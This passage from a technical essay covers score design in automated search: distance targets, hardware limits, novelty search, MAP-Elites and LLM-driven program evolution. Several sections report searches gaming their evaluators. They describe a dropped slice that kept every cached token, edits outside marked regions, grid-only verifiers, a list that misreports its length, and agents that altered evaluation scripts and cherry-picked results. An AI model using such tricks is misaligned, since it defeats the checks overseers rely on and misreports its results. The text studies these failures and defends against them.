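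Designers often care only that a property falls within an acceptable range. For a range from a to b, the distance is

d(x) = max(0, a − q(x), q(x) − b),

which is zero anywhere inside the range. Eckmann, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *LIMO*, used such a task to test molecule generators. Alongside penalised logP, which they call a "broken" metric, they measured how often each system produced molecules with a logP between −2.5 and −2.0. Diversity in the table is one minus the average similarity between pairs of molecules.

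| System | Molecules in range | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GCPN | 85.5% | 0.392 |
| JT-VAE | 11.3% | 0.846 |
| LIMO | 10.4% | 0.914 |
| MolDQN | 9.66% | 0.854 |
| GraphDF | 0% | – |

Longer molecules don't automatically score better here. But every molecule inside the range scores equally well, so a system can do well by producing many similar ones. GCPN had by far the highest success rate and the lowest diversity. LIMO hit the range about an eighth as often as GCPN, but its molecules were the most varied, and it produced 33 successful ones per second. Which system is better depends on whether a chemist needs one suitable molecule or a wide choice.

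A target range for logP also doesn't constrain any other property, so a molecule inside the range could still be toxic or impossible to make. The range doesn't correct errors in the logP estimate either.

### Runtime measured against a hardware limit

For computer programs, physics can supply the target. A graphics chip can do only so many operations per second and move only so much data to and from its memory. NVIDIA calls the shortest runtime that these limits allow the "speed of light":

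T_SOL = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

The formula uses the maximum because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems around this limit. A kernel with runtime Tₖ gets the score

S = 1 / (1 + (Tₖ − T_SOL)/(T_b − T_SOL)),

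where T_b is the runtime of a baseline program. Matching the baseline earns 0.5 and reaching the limit earns 1. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a runtime of 75 scores 0.67 and a runtime of 200 scores 0.25. An incorrect kernel scores 0 whatever its speed.

On a single problem, this score ranks correct kernels in the same order as their runtimes, because no kernel should be able to beat the limit. A search that keeps the fastest kernel would therefore make the same choices whether it used the score or the runtime. The limit shows how much improvement is left. Across the benchmark, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the original program and its remaining distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than the original and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

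They also report that S has a correlation of 0.98 with the fraction of the gap closed, compared with 0.81 for speedup. This is weak evidence for the score. If r is the fraction closed and the original program is the baseline, then S = 1/(2 − r), so the two must rise together.

The score also makes an average less sensitive to one extreme result. In the earlier example, one candidate has a kernel that skips its work and shows a 1,000-fold speedup, while a legitimate candidate makes all 50 kernels 20% faster. Suppose the limit for every kernel is half its baseline runtime. The legitimate candidate then averages 0.60. A candidate with one kernel at the limit and the other 49 at the baseline would average only 0.51.

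This protection depends on checking that no runtime is below the limit. A kernel with a 1,000-fold speedup would have a runtime far below the limit, and the formula would give it a score of 500. Lin and colleagues treat any runtime below the limit as a reason to investigate both the kernel and the calculation of the limit. An ordinary speedup score has no threshold beyond which a result becomes suspicious.

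### How firm is the limit?

These limits are calculated by SOLAR (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026). A language model first translates a program into a simpler form. SOLAR then checks the translation by comparing outputs, and ordinary code counts the operations and the data moved. This division of labour matters because a language model can make large errors when it estimates the limits directly. When Huang and colleagues tested this, the model was right for 224 of 270 programs, but 20 of its 46 errors were more than tenfold.

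Even a correctly calculated limit on runtime depends on its assumptions. One small program in the paper needs 83.9 million operations. If each step writes its result to the chip's main memory, the program moves 2.03 megabytes and can't finish in less than 1.00 microsecond. If the steps are combined so that the intermediate result never leaves the processor, it moves 0.99 megabytes and the limit falls to 0.82 microseconds. The limit also depends on the size of the processor's fast local memory. For single operations, measured runtimes averaged 4.3 times the limit when SOLAR calculated it with unlimited local memory, but only 1.9 times with a realistic size, so more than half of the apparent room for improvement came from assuming unlimited memory.

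The limit can also be too slow. SOLAR counts the operations in a given algorithm, and another algorithm may need fewer. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices together and then multiplying the result by a vector takes about a billion multiplications. Multiplying the vector by each matrix in turn gives the same answer with two million. In an example from a DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues found that the best order needed about half as many operations as working from left to right. SOLAR also uses only the shapes of the data, so it doesn't account for savings from data that repeat or have a useful structure. A kernel that runs faster than the limit can therefore be a real discovery, and rejecting such kernels automatically would be a mistake.

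### When the target is wrong

Distance scores penalise overshooting the target, even though the designers may want it. The "performance gap recovered" metric in Anthropic's experiment has the same form as faithfulness, but a value above 1 would mean that a model trained on weak labels had outperformed one trained on correct labels. Scoring by distance from 1 would rank this success below an exact tie. A one-sided distance, max(0, t − q), avoids the penalty by treating everything beyond the target as equally good, so it does not reward the search for going further.

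In open problems, nobody knows the right target. Suppose a designer searching for the 50-point graph with the most edges and no triangles or four-edge loops believed that the maximum was 170 edges. A distance score with that target would rank a 170-edge graph above the 175-edge Hoffman–Singleton graph. If the target were too high, say 1,000 edges, the score would rank legal graphs in the same order as simply counting their edges.

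Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, handles an uncertain target by measuring what is achievable first. MechRL trains a program to find circuits in the language model GPT-2 small by removing edges from a shortlist of 3,000. It defines faithfulness differently from Mueller and colleagues:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the next-word predictions of the full model and the circuit, and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. A divergence can't be negative, so this version of f never exceeds 1. But the shortlist leaves out some edges, and even keeping all 3,000 gives a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the behaviour. A common target of 0.95 would be impossible for some behaviours and easy for others. Khadka therefore sets the target τ slightly below the measured ceiling for each one.

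The search then tries to maximise

w(1 − k/3,000) − λ max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges kept and λ is large compared with w. Falling short of the target costs a lot, exceeding it earns nothing, and each removed edge earns a little.

The reward for removing edges is essential because a search could otherwise copy the target. A circuit containing every edge of the model behaves exactly like the model, so its distance is zero, but it explains nothing. Khadka's sparsity term, Wu and Barez's limit on the number of edges and Mueller and colleagues' range of sizes all guard against this. The same problem arises whenever a candidate can read its target. For example, a program scored on how closely its output matches a stored answer can get a perfect score by returning that answer.

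### When a small distance means little

A score can have the right target and still measure the distance badly. Faithfulness in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares only two possible answers. Suppose the full model gives "Ann" a probability of 60% and "Tom" 6%, while a circuit gives them 10% and 1%. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, so if this were the only test sentence, f would be exactly 1, even though the circuit gives other words a total probability of 89%. The divergence in Khadka's version covers all possible next words, so it would be at least 0.85 nats here.

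Averaging before measuring the distance can hide errors too. Suppose the full model's preference is equally strong on two sentences, and a circuit has f = 0 on one and f = 2 on the other. The circuit's average performance matches the model's, so the distance calculated from the averages is 0. Measuring the distance for each sentence and then averaging, as Wu and Barez's score does, gives 1.

The benchmark also gives small circuits little weight. It tests ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the results with straight lines, so the range from 50% to 100% makes up half of the score. A method whose circuits have f = 0 at every size up to 1% and f = 1 from 2% onwards would have a circuit-model distance of 0.014, about the same as the best results in the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,000 edges, this method would fail on every tested circuit of up to 320 edges,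 the ones a person has the best chance of understanding.

Researchers can use evidence from outside the score to check whether a small distance reflects something real. Khadka tested MechRL on seven behaviours it hadn't been trained on. Earlier studies had identified 44 components responsible for six of these behaviours, and MechRL's circuits included 42 of them. Removing a circuit from the model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size didn't reproduce it.

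Wu and Barez's evidence is more mixed. For each question they wrote or generated up to nine variants, built a circuit from each version and kept the one closest to the full model on the original question. On a broad set of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges averaged 0.6 on their score, while the standard method needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that level. However, selection alone can make a circuit look good. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits beat the standard method at sizes between about 50,000 and 200,000 edges. Random circuits did poorly at smaller sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the results for the compact circuits built from question variants.

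In another test, Wu and Barez used 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a gender bias. Switching off gender-related features in the best-scoring of ten circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring. The score did not use this measurement, so the result suggests that circuits closer to the target capture more of what the model is doing.

### Choosing parts by absolute size

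A good distance score for a whole circuit doesn't determine how a search should choose its edges. Nikankin and colleagues found that selecting edges by the absolute size of their effect can include too many harmful edges and make the circuit less faithful. This can happen even though the method seems to suit the circuit-model distance, which counts harmful edges as part of the explanation.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has four edges that contribute +6, +4, +3 and −5 to m, for a total of 8, and the empty circuit has m = 0.

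| Edges allowed | Selection by | Edges chosen | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | absolute size | +6, −5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | signed value | +6, +4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | absolute size | +6, −5, +4 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | signed value | +6, +4, +3 | 1.625 | 0.625 |

Selecting two edges by absolute size nearly cancels the behaviour. Selecting three this way works better than selecting three by signed value, which overshoots the target. Neither rule is reliable, because the distance to the target depends on the sum of the chosen effects. Selecting real edges is even harder, because the effect of removing two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

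Nikankin and colleagues tried reserving a share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filling the rest by absolute size. On validation data, this reduced the distance in three of six combinations of model and task and increased it in the other three, even though they tuned the share for each combination. They also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an exact optimiser that finds the set of edges with the highest total importance. Edge importance is itself a proxy score, and the optimiser raised the total considerably but barely improved faithfulness.

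### A target that a search can approach but never reach

Some distance scores can get arbitrarily close to zero even when no valid solution exists. The clearest example involves tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. The simplest tensors have the form a ⊗ b ⊗ c, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of these simple terms that add up to it. Rank matters in algorithm design because fast ways of multiplying matrices correspond to such sums. For example, AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications is a sum of 48 terms.

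Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and take the tensor

T = e₁⊗e₁⊗e₂ + e₁⊗e₂⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁.

T has rank 3, so it can't be written as a sum of two rank-one terms. It consists of two 2 × 2 slices, M₁ = [0 1; 1 0] and M₂ = [1 0; 0 0], where a semicolon separates the rows. If T were a sum of two such terms, M₂M₁⁻¹ would be diagonalisable. But M₂M₁⁻¹ = [0 1; 0 0], which is not diagonalisable.

Now consider this sum of two terms, where v^⊗3 means v⊗v⊗v:

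A = (1/ε)[(e₁ + εe₂)^⊗3 − e₁^⊗3].

Multiplying out the first cube gives e₁^⊗3 + εT, followed by terms in ε² and ε³. Subtracting e₁^⊗3 and dividing by ε leaves

A = T + ε(e₁⊗e₂⊗e₂ + e₂⊗e₁⊗e₂ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₁) + ε²e₂^⊗3.

The error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences, is ε√(3 + ε²), or about 1.7ε.

| ε | Size of coefficients | Error | Within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
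| 0.1 | 10 | 0.17 | No |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0017 | No |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |

An evaluator that accepts any error below 10⁻⁶ will wrongly report that T has a two-term decomposition. A search can keep improving its score by making ε smaller, so the coefficients grow without limit, much as the carbon chains did under penalised logP. The formula also gets less useful as its score improves. At ε = 10⁻¹², applying it to ordinary numbers requires subtracting two values of around a trillion, which standard double precision stores only to the nearest 0.0001 or so.

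The example comes from de Silva and Lim's *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*. They prove that T has no best two-term approximation under any continuous measure of error, so a different distance formula wouldn't help. They also prove that some coefficients must grow without limit whenever tensors of low rank approach one of higher rank. A randomly chosen three-dimensional tensor has a positive probability of having no best two-term approximation.

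A tensor's border rank is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it to any desired accuracy. *Tensor decompositions and algorithms, with applications to tensor learning* (2021) explains that a tensor whose border rank is lower than its rank has no closest tensor of that lower rank. T has rank 3 and border rank 2. The two-term formula may be a legitimate result for someone who needs only an approximation.

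If the goal is an exact decomposition, limiting the size of the coefficients helps. With the vectors scaled to length 1 and coefficients of at most 100, this family of sums can't reduce the error much below 0.017, so it fails the tolerance test. The definitive check is to convert the coefficients to exact fractions or whole numbers and verify the decomposition by algebra. The two-term sum then fails for every ε, because its error is never exactly zero.

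## Scores that point the search in the wrong direction

A search that follows improvements in a deceptive score gets stuck, because the steps towards a good solution score worse than what the search already has. This can happen even when the best solution has the best score and no candidate has an inflated score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them, and a person has to start by pushing them together.

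A distance score can mislead a search even when its target is correct. For example, a robot might start 10 metres due south of an exit, with a 12-metre wall running east to west 2 metres short of the exit. The wall is centred on the straight line from the start to the exit. The score is the straight-line distance from where the robot stops to the exit.

| Where the robot stops | Straight-line distance (m) | Shortest walk still to go (m) |
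|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 16.3 |
| Midpoint of the wall | 2 | 12.3 |
| Halfway from there to the wall's end | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| End of the wall | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 |

A search that keeps only improvements soon finds a robot that drives straight to the wall and stops there. Robots that then turn and follow the wall are closer to escaping, but they score worse. A robot has to travel more than 10 metres beyond the midpoint before it scores better than 2.

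The length of the remaining walk would be a better score, because it falls at every stage, but the designer needs a map of the maze to calculate it. In an open research problem, the equivalent score would be the amount of work remaining, which usually can't be known without knowing the solution. Woolley (2012) argues that the intermediate steps towards a goal often don't resemble the goal, so closeness to a target can mislead a search outside mazes too.

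A deceptive score can mislead only searches that build on their best candidates so far. It does not harm best-of-n, which uses the score only to pick a winner at the end, although best-of-n may need an enormous number of draws to include one good candidate.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley tested an algorithm that ignores progress towards the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In novelty search, the score of candidate x is

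ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁, …, μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of past candidates. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold joins the archive permanently. If k = 3 and the nearest recorded stopping places are 5, 6 and 7 metres away, a robot scores 6. A robot that stops at the wall where hundreds have stopped before scores almost nothing.

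The search still has to check whether each robot has reached the exit, but it does not need to rank the failures by how close they came to succeeding.

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer simulated robots through two mazes. They used NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared three ways of choosing parents: by distance to the exit, by novelty of the stopping place, and at random. All other settings were the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 networks. They later removed two outer walls from the harder maze so that robots could wander into empty space.

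| Maze | Distance to exit | Random | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 |

In the hard maze, selecting by distance worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search nearly always succeeded, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations, compared with 56,000 for the distance-based search. NEAT already protects networks with unusual structures, but this didn't prevent the distance-based search from failing, because networks with different structures can get stuck in the same place.

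Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so its results don't show how common the problem is. They also tried a standard task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs of each method, the best walkers averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres when the score was distance walked. More than 40% of the runs scored on distance walked ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling covers more ground than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

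Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary search to tune its best results, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

### Choosing what counts as different

One objection to novelty search is that it may produce endless pointless variety. It did so in the maze without its outer walls, where a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Lehman and Stanley reply that the distance score did no better there, and that most practical tasks limit what a candidate can do. They also suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum requirement.

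Increasing the number of possible behaviours does not necessarily slow novelty search much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route instead of its final position, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze about as quickly as before. The walls still limited where a robot could go. They also point out that NEAT tries simple networks first, which delays the most erratic routes.

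Another objection is that someone has to choose how to describe behaviour, and this choice can bring the original problem back. In the maze, however, coarse descriptions did surprisingly little damage. Lehman and Stanley divided the floor into grids of 24 different sizes and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations, although the worst grid, with 16 squares, made the search about three times slower.

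Novelty search did much worse when each robot was described only by its distance to the exit, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. In the example with the 12-metre wall, a robot that reaches the end of the wall is 6.3 metres from the exit, but so is one that drives 3.7 metres north from the start and stops. If the search has already recorded the second robot, the first does not count as new. A good description has to separate the useful intermediate steps from everything else, so the designer needs some idea of what those steps are like. Position is an obvious choice in a maze, but it is much harder to choose a description for a computer program.

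### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, keeps the original score but uses it only to compare candidates of the same kind. The designer chooses a few features, such as a molecule's size and its cost, and divides their possible values into cells. After filling some cells with random candidates, the algorithm repeats three steps:

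1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its candidate.
2. Measure the copy's score and features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy scores better than the occupant.

If the cells are squares of the maze floor, a robot that stops at the end of the wall competes only with others that stop in the same square. That robot survives even though the robot at the midpoint has a better score, and the two are equally likely to become the next parent. There are finitely many cells, unlike stopping places in an open maze, so the algorithm can't keep collecting variety forever.

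Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. The features were a network's connection cost and how far it divides into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary search, a version of novelty search and random sampling. It filled more cells and found better networks for them. Its single best network was also better, even though finding the best network was the conventional search's only objective. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

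They also traced the ancestry of four of the final networks and found that it often passed through distant parts of the map. This suggests that candidates of one kind served as steps towards good candidates of another kind.

A feature can also replace a term in the score when the designers don't know how much of something they want. An earlier project evolved soft robots that rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Rewarding bone in the score might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is a feature instead, the search looks for the best robot at each amount, and the designers can choose among them.

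The archive doesn't correct the score itself. If the evaluator overrates some candidates, they will take over every cell they can reach.

### Archives in language-model searches

AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from MAP-Elites, although *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that its designers published few details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, runs several separate populations, or islands, each with its own MAP-Elites grid. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses the same arrangement to evolve search-engine algorithms, and its features are code length and difference from other programs. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an AI agent receives a list of the best program in each cell, with its scores and a short description, and decides which to build on. The list occasionally includes programs from neighbouring islands.

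Code length is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how a program works. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a task in which a program assigns AI models to graphics chips. Refining a rule that always picks the least busy chip soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as packing items into bins. A rough first attempt at the packing method could easily score below a polished version of the simple rule. If the two programs are similar in length and equally unlike the rest, they fall into the same cell and the archive discards the lower-scoring packing program.

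The evidence on whether these archives help is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with simply keeping the top scorers and found that MAP-Elites was clearly necessary for beating AlphaEvolve's results. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 30 search methods, four language models, three mathematical problems and more than 3.1 million generated candidates. Its baseline always modified the best program found so far, an approach that would quickly make a search stagnate, according to *RankEvolve*. No method was reliably best, and the versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods, such as one that occasionally picks a random earlier program instead of the best.

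These results don't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites, because the full OpenEvolve design also includes islands and extra example programs in the prompt. The three problems may also not be very deceptive. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's early score strongly predicted its final score, and that stopping weak runs early and giving their budget to stronger ones improved results. On a badly deceptive problem, that policy would discard the runs about to succeed. A language model can also rewrite a whole program in one step, which may let it cross gaps that would stop a search limited to small changes.

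Variety can come from the generator as well as the archive. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse when it used only the most capable language models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones too. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas, although usually worse, added useful variety.

### Searches that revise their own objective

Designers can also avoid deception by changing the score during the search, for example by setting a series of tasks that each prepare for the next. Lehman and Stanley note that designers who do this by hand need to know the intermediate steps. Some recent systems use language models to revise the score instead.

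EvoX changes the search strategy but not how solutions are scored. When progress stalls, a language model rewrites the rules for choosing parents and prompting for changes. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX beat other systems on most of nearly 200 tasks. But it rates each set of rules by how much the best score rises over a fixed number of steps, so rules that produce only low-scoring intermediate solutions in that time get no credit.

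In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models revise the score itself. Their system designed solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. They wanted solvers that stay fast on very large problems, but testing at that scale takes a lot of computation, and a solver that is fast with 100 variables may be very slow with 1,000.

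Some agents planned and wrote solvers, while an "objective agent" wrote scoring functions. Each scoring function was Python code that turned a solver's test results into one number, where lower was better. Before writing a new one, the objective agent received the existing functions, recent results and advice from a supervising "meta-agent". The project accumulated 42 scoring functions, including one written by a person, and 414 solvers.

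The system combines the functions instead of replacing one with the next. Each function ranks all the solvers, and Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A function's weight is proportional to

max(m, 0) × 0.9ᵃ,

where m is its median τ with the other functions and a is its age in rounds. For example, a function with m = 0.8 that is five rounds old gets 0.47 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and one with m = −0.1 gets nothing. A solver's combined score is the weighted average of its ranks. The meta-agent can also raise or lower the weight of any function.

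Early scoring functions fitted a curve to results on small problems and extrapolated to 2,000 variables. Later ones rewarded the largest problems a solver had solved. This change affected the ranking of design 247, a solver tested only up to 320 variables. Its results fitted a favourable curve almost perfectly, so the human-written function ranked it second, above a solver that had succeeded with 1,810 variables. The combined score put design 247 in 172nd place.

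### Who judges the objectives?

Scoring well on a new objective doesn't show that the objective is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a fixed measure, reach, which is the largest problem size at which a solver solves more than half of 100 test problems within a set budget. They also tested the leading solver on new problems generated after the search. On problems with 2,560 variables, it needed a median of about 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the starting solver had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

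The search found a much better solver, but this result doesn't show that revising the objective was the reason. To test that, Zhang and colleagues ran further searches with different scoring arrangements, all starting from a solver with a reach of 453.

| Scoring arrangement | New solvers | Final reach |
|---|---|---|
| Combined and revised functions | 166 | 1,280 |
| The same, without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
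| Fixed human-written function, run 1 | 166 | 2,560 |
| Fixed human-written function, run 2 | 166 | 640 |
| Fixed function written by a language model | 62 | 905 |
| Fixed share of 320-variable problems solved | 62 | 453 |

The best result came from a run with a fixed objective, the same human-written function that had overrated design 247. That run also produced the fastest solver at 2,560 variables, but a second run with the same function reached only 640 variables. The combined score may give steadier results, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but one or two runs of each arrangement are too few to establish this.

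Zhang and colleagues reject using a single higher-level objective to choose objectives, because it would push the same problem up one level. However, their weighting rule acts much like such an objective, because it determines which scoring functions count. The rule uses agreement as a proxy for quality, but functions written by the same language model can agree because they share a mistake. A group of 23 similar functions held 74% of the total weight, and the meta-agent's adjustments raised this to 90%. The meta-agent compares the functions with a human-written research goal, but it runs on the same language model as the agent that writes the functions.

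The proxy problem has therefore moved to the judge of objectives. This can still help, because a judge that reviews 42 scoring functions can detect that one of them favours untested solvers, though it will miss whatever all the tests leave out. Every test in the search used "planted" problems, whose generator picks a solution first and then writes clauses that fit it. On hard problems without a planted solution, the leading solver needed 124,000 steps at 640 variables, compared with 71,000 for the tuned starting solver. On an easier set without planted solutions, the leading solver was about three times faster.

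Reach is not fully independent of the search either. The agents could see the schedule of test sizes and budgets, and many of the later functions rewarded reach on it. Zhang and colleagues kept the schedule fixed. In earlier trials with fewer restrictions, agents had changed evaluation scripts and selected favourable results.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, describe SAGA, a system that examines its best candidates, proposes new objectives and writes code to score them. When SAGA searched for antibiotics with fixed objectives, it raised predicted activity but lowered drug-likeness. When it could revise its objectives, it detected this trade-off and added scores for drug-likeness and for how well a molecule resists being broken down in the body. The new molecules then did better on a computed measure of drug-likeness,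 but this is weak evidence because SAGA had just started optimising something similar, and laboratory tests are a more independent check.

Du and colleagues then made SAGA's top 28 molecules and tested them on *E. coli* bacteria. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. In a separate project on small antibody-like proteins, SAGA's combined score separated those that bound their target from those that didn't (p = 0.03), while no single standard measure did. This is direct evidence that the revised score tracked binding. The antibiotic test doesn't show whether revising the objectives helped, because all 28 molecules came from SAGA and none from a search with fixed objectives.

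## How searches exploit faults in the evaluator

An evaluator is a program, so it can contain mistakes. Even a score with the right target and a sensible shape can be wrong if the code that computes it skips a check or relies on unverified information from the candidate.

### A requirement that nobody enforced

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so it doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate rated the tokens and returned the positions of those to keep. Its score was the model's accuracy with the reduced cache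 on RULER, a set of long-text tasks.

Two of four runs produced policies that discarded nothing from the cache, although they were set to discard 88% of it. These policies scored 95.6, and the model scores 95.7 with the full cache, so they seemed to save a great deal of memory with almost no loss in score.

The original code ended with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The `argpartition` call reorders all the positions so that the k highest-rated tokens come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only the last k. In both runs the language model had dropped `[-k:]`. If five tokens have ratings of 9, 2, 7, 1 and 4 and there is room for two, the correct code returns the positions of the 9 and the 7, while the broken code returns all five positions in a new order. The evaluator did not check how many positions the code returned.

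The fault had given both policies the same score. Poudel and colleagues added a check that the number of positions equals the budget, restored the missing code in both policies and ran them again. One then scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing method designed by hand, scores 69.2, so the first policy was nearly as good and the second was close to useless.

The evaluator now treats a violation as invalid output instead of just lowering the score. With only a penalty, a policy that kept every token might still have won, just as an illegal graph wins when λ is too small. The check is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because their totals can't match the budget exactly. It requires only that the kept positions are distinct and valid, and that the number of tokens kept is the same for every text in a batch. A policy that kept every token could meet these conditions,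 so it would be useful to add the separate test for this that Poudel and colleagues propose among their fixes.

In a later run of 1,500 iterations, the search rewrote code outside the rating formula, which comments in the starting program marked as the only editable part. By iteration 1,073, the best policy had a valid score of 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264, a new policy scored 95.6, but the language model had rewritten the selection function, which lay outside the markers, and had again left out `[-k:]`. Poudel and colleagues report the earlier, valid policy as the run's result, although the search did not retain it.

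The markers were only comments. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applies edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues propose stating the rule in the prompt and rejecting edits outside the markers, which takes about ten lines of code. Either an enforced boundary or the length check would have stopped this failure. The length check is more general because it tests the output, so it works whichever line is at fault.

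### A condition tested only at sample points

A "leaky verifier" was one cause of what Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's "cheating phenomenon". Such a verifier tests a condition only at selected points, even though the condition must hold everywhere.

Suppose a search is looking for a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The right answer is the function that is zero everywhere, with an average of 0. The evaluator computes the average accurately but tests for negative values only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

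f(x) = −A sin²(10πx).

At every grid point 10πx is a multiple of π, so f is exactly 0 and passes the test. Halfway between grid points f equals −A, and its average is −A/2. With A = 100 the average is −50. The leak lets the search lower the average without limit by raising A, although the best value in the original problem is 0.

A finer grid only changes which functions wrongly pass. With 1,000 intervals, the evaluator would reject this function but accept −A sin²(1000πx). Drawing new random test points for each candidate works better, since a single random point would almost certainly catch either function. But if a function is negative only on a stretch of width 0.001, 100 random points will all miss that stretch about 90% of the time, and the dip can be arbitrarily deep.

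An evaluator that checks f only at grid points can rule out negative values between them if there is a limit on how steep f can be. If f can't change by more than L per unit of x and the grid points are h apart, f can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest grid point. Requiring f to be at least Lh/2 at every grid point therefore guarantees that it is never negative. However, this test also rejects some valid functions, including the zero function.

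Interval arithmetic can prove the condition without such a margin. As *Separating MAX 2-AND, MAX DI-CUT and MAX CUT* (2022) explains, it calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and returns a range that is certain to contain every value of the function. Take g(x) = x² − x + 0.3, whose lowest value is 0.05. For x between 0 and 1, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so g lies between −0.7 and 1.3. This range includes negative values, so the method splits the interval in half and tries again on each part. Once the pieces are 1/32 wide, every range is positive, which completes the proof. If the lowest value were exactly 0, the splitting might never end.

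A project can use a quick test during the search and leave the proof until the end. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) describes a search for short programs that approximate functions such as 2ˣ. The search scored each program at finitely many points, so in principle a winner could divide by zero somewhere between them, and the paper gives a proof that this never happens. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for upper bounds on the exponent, which describes how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and a separate step then recalculated the bound with exact fractions, rounding every logarithm in the safe direction. A final proof of this kind guards against publishing a false result, but the search may already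 have used all its computing time on candidates that fail.

### A candidate that changes what the evaluator measures

AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function, but a candidate can still change what the function does. One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that the search had created a new type of list in which it "updated the meaning of length".

The study doesn't describe that evaluator, but a simple example shows how the trick can work. In Python, `len(x)` returns the length that the object x reports, and a program can define a kind of list that reports any length. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible in a square with every pair at least a certain distance apart. The evaluator goes through the list to check the distances, then uses `len` to count the points. A candidate that returns three well-spaced points in a list with a reported length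 of 1,000 passes the distance check and scores 1,000.

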